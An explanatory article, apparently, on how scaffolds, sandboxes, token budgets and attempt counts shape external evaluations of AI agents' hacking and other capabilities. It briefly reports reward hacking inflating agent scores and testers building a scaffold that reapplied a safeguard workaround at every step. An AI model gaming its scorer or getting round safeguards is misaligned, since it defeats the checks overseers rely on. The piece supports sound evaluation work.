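# Tools, scaffolds and compute budgets in external evaluations of AI agents

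## What an external evaluation of an AI agent needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a terminal command. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. These agents write software and operate computers with little supervision, and some can find and exploit security holes. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let outside bodies test their models, often before release. These external evaluators include the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research, the security company Irregular and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks and reports how many it completed.

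When an agent fails to break into a test network, it may lack the ability, or the test's limits may have been too tight. The score is the same in both cases. For example, AISI runs a simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

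This worry hardly arose with earlier language models. The tester sent a question, the model answered, and a grader marked the answer, so the model had little chance of running out of resources. Agent tests are more complicated. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that they evaluate the model and the software around it together, and that an early mistake can affect everything that follows. At first, the limits on a run still made little difference, because agents lost track of their work or could not recover from errors, and longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reports that this changed for hacking tasks in about November 2025 and leaves open how far the change extends to other fields.

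In AI evaluation, elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Under-elicitation occurs when a test draws out less than the model is capable of. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) classes avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

### One run, step by step

In a capture-the-flag task, a common exercise in computer security, the agent has to find a secret string, called the flag, stored somewhere on a deliberately vulnerable server. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first prompt until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit.

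The run begins in the scaffold, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries. (Some sources, including OpenAI, call it a "harness".) The scaffold assembles the opening prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools and how to call them, and the task itself. The tester's choice of what to include can matter a good deal. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) released more than 18,000 runs in which an agent had to find and operate a published scientific model. In their main experiments, the information in the prompt had a larger effect than either running time or model size.

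The scaffold then sends the prompt to the developer's endpoint, the network address at which the developer's servers answer requests. The endpoint returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to scan the target server for open ports. The model cannot scan anything by itself, so the scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the evaluator has prepared. Without code execution, the test would measure whether the model can describe an attack, which is usually easier than carrying one out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a command line and Python for software and mathematics tasks, but not for written questions on medicine and general expert knowledge.

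Internet access matters here too. An agent that can reach the web can download a missing library or read the manual of the program it is attacking. It can also find a published solution to the task or run commands that reach machines unrelated to the test. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* suggests using static copies of websites because live pages change, and scores may change with them. A single setting does not always control all access. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent, whose sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions, so an evaluator who wants an agent offline has to check each tool separately.

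Once the command has finished, the scaffold adds its output to the history and calls the model again with the full history. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens it can read and write in one call. To continue past that limit, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among the models they used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better on its simulated networks with compaction, so an evaluation without it would understate the model's ability. Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, where the scaffold had to clear the context completely and start again from handover notes.

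The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. Evaluators set limits because runs cost money and an agent can get stuck with no realistic chance of finishing. The main limits are a token budget (the most tokens the run may use), a turn limit and a limit on wall-clock time (the real time that passes). Definitions of a "turn" differ. AISI's *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for the institute's testing software Inspect, defines a turn as a single call to the model. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's request and the agent's closing message, which could include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 300 turns that is tight under AISI's definition would therefore hardly restrict an agent under Bolin's.

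Wiedmann and colleagues limited their runs to 5, 10 or 20 minutes instead of a number of steps, because one step might be a quick file read and the next the retraining of a model. But a clock limit also counts the time an agent spends waiting for a busy server, so an agent on a slow endpoint gets fewer turns than the same agent on a fast one. Inspect therefore offers a second measure, working time, which excludes most waiting, including retries after the developer's endpoint has rejected a request for exceeding its rate limit.

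The last step is scoring. For a capture-the-flag task, a program compares the submitted string with the flag. In other tasks, the grader inspects the state of the sandbox, because an agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. An agent can also fool the grader through reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the task or its scorer instead of doing the intended work. Evaluators must also decide how many times the agent may submit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run, and in one version of the experiment they told the agent after each submission whether it was right.

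Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, and AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". Unless someone reads the logs, an exhausted budget then looks the same as an inability to solve the task. Wiedmann and colleagues assign no score to a run that times out, so timeouts don't lower their average as they would under Inspect's convention. A failure can also come from a faulty task rather than a weak agent or a tight limit. When a capable model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task first, since the usual cause is a fault in its wording or its grader.

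A single run is weak evidence of what an agent can do. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in their scores came from repeating the same set-up. Evaluators therefore make several attempts, and have to state whether they count one success or require success every time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. For a hacking test, the first number is often more relevant, because an intruder may need to get in only once.

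### What a token budget pays for

Token budgets sound enormous to anyone who thinks of tokens as words on a page. Most of the tokens in a long run are repeats. Take an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to the history with every turn, made up of some reasoning, a command and the command's output. The model rereads the whole history each time, so the first turn uses 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and turn *n* uses 1,000 × *n*. After *N* turns the total is

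1,000 × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2.

If an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history each turn and the model rereads the whole history every time, a 200-turn run uses 20.1 million tokens, although the history contains only 200,000 tokens of distinct text. A cap of 2.5 million tokens stops the run at about turn 70, roughly a third of the way through. This count excludes the opening prompt, which the model also rereads every turn, and any discount for cached text.

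The cap in the example comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which allows 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap so that results remain comparable over the years, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

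Total token use grows with the square of the number of turns, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the number of turns. With 10 million tokens, this agent would reach about turn 140. If the scaffold compacted the history into a 10,000-token summary at turn 130, when it reached 130,000 tokens, the full 200 turns would use about 12 million tokens instead of 20 million, but the agent would lose whatever the summary left out.

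The counting rule matters even more. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but an evaluator can set it to count only the model's output. A limit of 500,000 tokens would stop the example run at turn 31 under the default rule, but would not stop it within 200 turns if only output counted. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the developer's servers can reuse earlier computation through caching. Bolin explains that the work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. Caching therefore lowers the bill without changing the count of all tokens.

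For these reasons, some evaluators prefer to publish a capability curve, which plots success rate against the budget allowed, rather than a single score at one budget. Irregular has proposed also reporting the cost per success, which is the total monetary cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A separate statistical literature covers what can still be inferred from a score at a single budget cap.

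### Who controls the conditions

The testing configuration consists of the model variant, tools, scaffold, budget, time, attempts and network access. No single party controls all of it. Control is usually divided as follows, though individual agreements differ.

| Condition | Who usually controls it | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant and endpoint | Developer | Which version answers, and with which safeguards |
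| Rate limits | Developer | How fast runs proceed and how many can go on at once |
| Free tokens | Developer | How many long runs the evaluator can afford |
| Guidance on set-up | Developer | How close the scaffold comes to the model's best |
| Access window | Developer | Days available to build, run and repeat tests |
| Tasks, scoring and staff | Evaluator | What the test measures, and who reads the logs |
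| Sandbox, code execution and internet access | Evaluator | What the agent's commands can do and reach |
| Scaffold, including compaction | Often the evaluator, sometimes the developer | Tools, memory and recovery from errors |
| Token budget, turn limit, time limit, attempts | Evaluator, within the developer's supply | When a run ends and how many follow |

The access window is the number of days an evaluator may use a model before its release or before a report is due. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what developers provide into access to the model, information about it, and time. It says that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks. Evaluators who have only the public version of a model are worse off, because its safeguards can hide what the model can do and its rate limits may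 allow too few runs for a statistically significant result.

An external evaluator can depend on the developer for both computing power and advice on set-up. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on AI companies' products, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI says that it shares advice on maximum elicitation and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The developer probably knows best which scaffold suits its model, but it also has a stake in the result, and an outsider with a few days of access has little chance to find out whether a better set-up exists.

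The evaluator has less freedom than the last row of the table suggests. The hacking suite in the study by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. One model could therefore use up to 17.75 billion tokens, though a run ends early when the agent succeeds. If the developer's endpoint handled 2 million tokens a minute, using the full allowance would take about six days of continuous running, not counting time to fix broken tasks or repeat failed runs. An evaluator with a week of access would have to reduce the number of tasks, the runs per task or the token budget.

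## What a score under a limited budget can show

If an evaluator stops a run at 10 million tokens before the agent has succeeded, the run shows only that the agent would have needed more than 10 million tokens to succeed, if it could succeed at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they don't know how much longer those patients will live.

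In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) set out to predict, before each task, an upper limit on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. If a run reaches the step cap without success, the evaluator learns only that the agent would have needed more steps or would never have succeeded. Treating every stopped run as one that would have exceeded the predicted limit makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring stopped runs makes the limits fail too often. Their method picks at random which runs to continue and weights the results accordingly, so if one run in ten continues, each of those that exceeds its predicted limit counts as ten. An evaluator who cannot give every run a large budget could similarly continue a random tenth of the stopped runs to estimate how many would have succeeded after the cap.

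A stopped run is also different from a wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts by one small model to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token limit. A pass/fail score counts the last two as failures, although only the second gave a wrong answer.

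A score that leaves out unfinished runs can be much higher than the agent's success rate within the budget. If 20 of 100 runs finish correctly, 5 finish wrongly and 75 hit the cap, accuracy among finished runs is 80%, but the agent succeeded within the budget only 20% of the time. Jiang and colleagues point out that the group of finished runs changes with the budget, so accuracy figures at two budgets describe different groups of runs. Wiedmann and colleagues leave timeouts unscored, so their average has this weakness, but they publish the number of completed runs beside it.

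AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled human would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most when judging dangerous capabilities.

A score under a limited budget is easier to interpret if we know why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the agents got no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, used up the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, only 1.9% did, and the rest ended in repeated answers, so more tokens alone would probably have changed little on that benchmark.

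### The capability curve

A success rate at one budget throws away the moment at which each success came. McFadyen and colleagues use those moments to draw the capability curve. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run's own curve is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

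and the capability curve is the average over all *N* runs:

*S*(*t*) = (*S*₁(*t*) + … + *S*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

If five runs are each capped at 10 million tokens and three succeed, at 2, 6 and 9 million, the success rate is zero for budgets below 2 million, 20% from 2 million, 40% from 6 million and 60% from 9 million. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the agent would not have worked differently if it had known its budget was small.

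This curve can never fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at every later point, but real performance can get worse with more time. In one astronomy task, Wiedmann and colleagues scored agents by how well their predictions fitted the data, where 1 is a perfect fit and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. With more time, the score fell from −0.43 to −0.71 for agents given no extra information, which is consistent with agents pursuing a wrong approach further. It rose from −0.61 to −0.38 for agents that were told how to operate the model they were using.

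To see whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where *y* is the score in per cent. The divisor, about 0.301, converts growth per doubling into growth per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 40% at half the cap to 43% at the cap, *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The 43% is then a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount with every doubling. If that held here, ten times the budget would bring the score to about 53%, but nobody knows in advance where such a trend will bend.

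McFadyen and colleagues describe growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak, a convention they use for describing curves. With few runs, one or two late successes can move a model across that threshold. Their hacking suite has 355 runs per model (71 tasks, five runs each), so one late success gives a growth of 0.9 points and two give 1.9. Their mathematics set has only 12 tasks, or 60 runs per model under each feedback condition, so one late success gives a growth of 5.5 points.

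When a score stops rising as the token budget grows, the model may have reached its limit. The scaffold may also be losing track of the work once the context fills up, or a turn limit may be ending runs before they can use the tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets the agent complete new tasks, but these budgets would hold only for the scaffold used in the test.

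### What a few failures rule out

Evaluators often give a model five attempts at a task. If all five fail, the model may still be able to do it. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails five independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 45%. Five failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds in almost half of its runs. Ten failures lower the upper bound on the success rate to 26%. Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 consecutive failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

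These bounds apply only at the budget tested. A model that fails 299 times at 2 million tokens may still succeed regularly at 20 million.

Many reports calculate error bars with the textbook formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which estimates uncertainty from the observed success rate. If a model fails all five runs, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though five failures don't prove that the model never succeeds. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the formula needs many independent samples, which evaluations of language models rarely have. They recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods suited to small samples. Independence matters particularly for agent tests, because five runs on each of 71 tasks give less information about how the model would do on new tasks than one run on each of 355 tasks would.

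### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can spend them on one long run or on 25 runs of 2 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Whether 25 short runs would do better than the long one depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, which can't be worked out from the 5% rate alone.

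*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) gives the general formula. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the result for the whole test is the average of these chances over all tasks. Each row below describes a model that succeeds in 5% of its short runs.

| How the successes are spread | Tasks solved at least once in 25 short runs |
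|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 72% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 46% |
| 30% of tasks have a one-in-six chance, the rest none | 30% |
| The same 5% of tasks succeed every time, the rest never | 5% |

The 72% is the best case, because any unevenness between tasks lowers the result, and real tasks are very uneven. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average over problems usually fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates came to account for most of the remaining failures. Meir and colleagues write the average failure rate after *k* attempts as proportional to *k*^(−α), with α usually below 1. If α is 0.5,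 halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

When α is below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, so an evaluator with a few days of access who stays with each task until the model solves it will eventually get stuck. Meir and colleagues prove that trying every unsolved task once before starting another round solves the most tasks on average for any given number of attempts.

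Their proof does not establish how long each attempt should be. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) addresses a similar question for randomized algorithms. Suppose half of all runs would succeed within 3 million tokens, but the average is 20 million because some take far longer. Stopping every run at 3 million gives each an even chance of success, so the average number of runs needed is two and the average total is at most 6 million tokens. Restarting therefore reduces the average total whenever the median is less than half the mean. It makes no difference if the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the run has lasted. If a task needs a fixed amount of work, runs too short to complete it will fail. A thousand runs of 10 million tokens would not have completed AISI's simulated network attack if, as in its tests, success took at least 30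 million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones by splitting the same total budget over one, two, five or ten runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%, and splitting the budget helped once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On the mathematics tasks, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and the gain did not appear until 9 to 10 million tokens. Three of the six models, including the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the experiment, did worse on the mathematics tasks with ten short runs than with one long run. These models date from March 2026 or earlier. If the pattern holds for their successors, a test made up of many short runs will miss more and more of what new models can do.

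### Cost per success

A 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again for a few dollars. Cost per success reflects both the success rate and the price of each attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples. On one hacking challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder one, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that challenges with such manageable costs should count as practically solved.

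The budget cap affects this figure in two ways. Lorenz's formula for restarts shows how. If a share *p* of runs succeeds before the cap *t*, and a successful run uses *c* tokens on average, then

tokens per success = *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p* + *c*.

The first part is the number of tokens used by failed runs before each success. Every failed run uses the full cap. With a very small cap, almost nothing succeeds, so *p* is close to zero and the number of tokens per success is enormous. Raising the cap lets more runs finish and brings that number down. Past a certain point, the additional tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, and the number rises again. AISI and Irregular found this dip on their difficult challenges.

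On Irregular's harder challenge, the cost per success was probably rising with the budget. Successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because they stopped at the goal, compared with $40.18 across all runs. If every success came within $10, a $10 cap would have left the success rate unchanged and brought the cost per success below $241.

The token cap that uses the fewest tokens per success is a poor guide to a model's maximum capability. In AISI's example, runs capped at 2 million tokens succeed 5% of the time and use about 40 million tokens per success, while runs capped at 50 million succeed 30% of the time and use at least 117 million. An evaluator minimising tokens per success would choose the shorter runs, although they may succeed only on the easiest tasks.

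The estimated cost per success is also imprecise when it rests on few successes. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the count was that small, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between $190 and $38,000. When a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before they stopped. Failure after spending $10,000 on tokens is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after spending $2.

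### How a score can come out too high

The errors described so far all make a model look weaker than it is. Treating a score as a lower bound also assumes that the successes are real and that the agent had no help it would lack in practice.

Telling an agent whether its answer is right can raise its score considerably. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the chance to resubmit added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the agent learned after each submission whether it was correct, and 9 points when it did not. They had removed the multiple-choice questions beforehand, because an agent with up to 999 submissions could have tried each option until one was right. Feedback also helped significantly on one of the two software benchmarks, but not on the mathematics, command-line or medical tasks.

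Whether such feedback is fair depends on the task. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, and a programmer can run the tests, but a doctor with a difficult case has nobody to check the first diagnosis and ask for another if it is wrong.

Resubmission raises scores even without feedback if only one of the submitted answers has to be correct. But a user who receives five different answers has to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

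Reward hacking can be a more serious problem. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once successes achieved by reward hacking no longer counted. A larger budget gives an agent more time both to solve the task and to find a flaw in the scorer. Evaluators who see scores still rising near the budget cap should therefore read the logs of the late successes before they attribute the rise to greater capability.

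### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI distinguishes between claims about what a model can do at its best, which of two models is better, and how well safeguards hold. A test setup that suits one kind of claim can be wrong for the others.

To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the best scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have, even if another model would need a different set-up. The evaluator should also turn the safeguards off or count refusals separately, because otherwise a refusal looks like an inability to do the task.

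Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and a scaffold that is either shared or drawn from a small set fixed in advance. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps the budget equal. An equal budget can still favour one model, because a model whose score levels off early may lead at 2.5 million tokens and trail at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want comparisons to cover a wide range of budgets. The same number of tokens can also cost more for one model than for the other, and the same money buys more attempts with the cheaper one.

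Testing safeguards requires a model with its safeguards switched on and a determined attacker. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its team found a way around the safeguards and used OpenAI's Codex to build a scaffold that reapplied the workaround at every step. A tester who typed in harmful requests one at a time might have reported that the safeguards held. A failed attack shows only that nobody got past the safeguards in the time available.

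One objection to large budgets is that nearly any system looks dangerous if the tester spends without limit. OpenAI raises this about safeguards, warning that too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. Irregular would tie the cap to what the relevant attackers could spend, with some allowance for attackers who have better tools than the evaluator. It thinks criminals who try many targets and need only an occasional success could afford $100 or even $1,000 per operation. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than that, about $10 on average and never more than $60.

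I think this answers the objection for attackers of that kind.

Cost is a weaker measure of danger for a single, well-defended target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block further attempts. Irregular accepts that the chance of success in the first few tries can matter more there than the cost, and a test that allows hundreds of unnoticed failures will overstate the danger. Falling prices can instead cause a test to understate it. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year, so a cap based on what attackers can afford when a model is released may be too low while people are still using the model.

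## Experiments that vary the token budget

To find out what a cap hides, evaluators can let agents run far past it and draw the capability curve from the results.

### Hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results for models released in or before November 2025. Each ran a selection of its own private hacking tasks, AISI with up to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns. These limits are hard to compare. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history each turn would use about 500 million tokens in 1,000 turns if it reread the full history every time, but both organisations kept the history short, which makes the figure much lower.

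Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in AISI's full suite of 71. Some of these may have gone unsolved at the smaller budget by chance, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens will fail in all of ten runs about 35% of the time.

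AISI considers its samples large enough to show that the budget matters but too small to give precise success rates. It could not determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. Older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models.

A single run in Irregular's evaluations cost less than $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few.

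Neither organisation found the budget at which hacking scores stop rising. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's data with later models included and found that all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI has since tested budgets above 100 million tokens, where the latest models scored even higher.

### Five benchmarks outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in other fields. They used three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6), all in the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks (23,880 runs in total), five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

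Besides TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a second model grades against doctors' criteria). For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own cap with the score at the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

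| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Cap in the experiment | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

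The token cap on TerminalBench was only 1.4 times the usual budget, so the small average gain there doesn't show that the usual budget is sufficient. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and their scores rose faster per tenfold increase in tokens than on Humanity's Last Exam, where the cap was 78 times the usual budget. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens in this scaffold.

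AISI's own summary of this research gives a quite different impression, reporting that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two accounts are compatible because they measure gains from different starting budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured the TerminalBench gain from 7.3 million tokens, their estimate of what an agent uses in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task in the benchmark. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the low end of their range for a usual TerminalBench budget is only 932,000 tokens, close to AISI's starting point. Most of the improvement therefore comes between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens.

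AISI does not say whether the 25% is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. The models solved about two thirds of the software tasks in single runs at the caps. If the rise was 25 points, they would have solved about 42% at 1 million tokens, and if it was relative, about 53%. Either way, stopping an evaluation at 1 million tokens misses a large part of what these models can do.

It is also hard to know which budget is usual. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found no token limit in 42.

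### How certain the gains are

The ± figures for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are about as large as the gains. They probably describe how much the gains vary across the six models. The FrontierMath gain without feedback, for example, is 11.4 ± 12.8 points. An ordinary error bar of that size would allow a loss, but a capability curve cannot fall. If the figures are standard deviations across models, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 0 to 23 points on FrontierMath and about 1 to 23 on Humanity's Last Exam.

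On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. An average over all six models therefore understates how much extra tokens help a new model. FrontierMath is also the weakest of the five data sets, with only 12 tasks, so a single task that a model solves every time adds 8 points to its score. The tasks are public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

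Feedback on correctness nearly doubled the gain from extra tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. The models have no tools and at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, so they use a long run largely to try further answers. An agent that learns its answer was wrong has a reason to look for another, but one that gets only a neutral acknowledgement tends to repeat itself, which ends the run.

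On the other benchmarks, feedback hardly changed the gain from the extra budget. The gain on FrontierMath was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, and the gain on TerminalBench was 1.2 points with feedback and 1.3 without. But agents on TerminalBench needed only 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without, to reach 90% of their total gain from resubmitting.

### Why newer models gain more

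A fixed token cap could be less of a problem for newer models if they need fewer tokens for the same task, since they would finish more of their work before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by separating three kinds of progress: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of its runs (reach), how often it solves them (reliability), and how many output tokens a solution takes (efficiency).

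Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, including the hacking suite. On the hacking tasks it could solve, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On TerminalBench it needed about a third fewer. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

From the oldest to the newest model, the share of tasks within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking suite and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three, the gains were largest among the harder tasks, which also tend to need the most tokens. A cap that is now generous for tasks that were already within reach can therefore still be too low for the newly reachable ones.

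AISI concludes that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, but the evidence is strong only for hacking. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rises once it has begun to solve tasks, and correlated that slope with the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking suite, with ten models. It was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which with only six models could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.14), and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages don't show.

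### How the budget changes a time horizon

Evaluators calculate a time horizon by arranging tasks according to the time a skilled human needs and fitting a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate. In a common form of this curve, the chance of success at a task that takes a human time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

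A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model's success rate drops below 80% at a shorter task length. AISI calculated this length, the 80% horizon, on its hacking suite at two caps. For the best current models, it was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more, according to AISI's earlier account of the suite. Few human timings exist for those six. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run at 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth in every run without the cap. When an agent solves nearly all the longest tasks, the data give little indication of the task length at which its success would fall to 80%. AISI's later estimates use a penalised fit, which keeps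 the curve from taking extreme shapes and so still produces an estimate, but that estimate depends partly on the penalty. With β at 1, an 80% horizon of 14 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 56 hours, almost five times the length of the longest task.

The direction of the effect is much more secure than its size, because a longer run cannot undo an earlier success.

The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. Raising it multiplies newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which makes the trend line steeper. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every 80 days at the lower cap would double every 50 days at the higher one. Over a year, it would grow about 24-fold at the lower cap and about 158-fold at the higher one.

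The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the 2.5-million-token cap and 40 to 50 days at the higher cap. AISI's earlier estimate, also at the 2.5-million-token cap, was 4.7 months, or about 143 days. Most of the apparent acceleration since then therefore comes from newer models and a different period. The higher cap accounts only for the further drop to 40 to 50 days, and part of that drop depends on horizons longer than the longest task.

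### Human time and tokens

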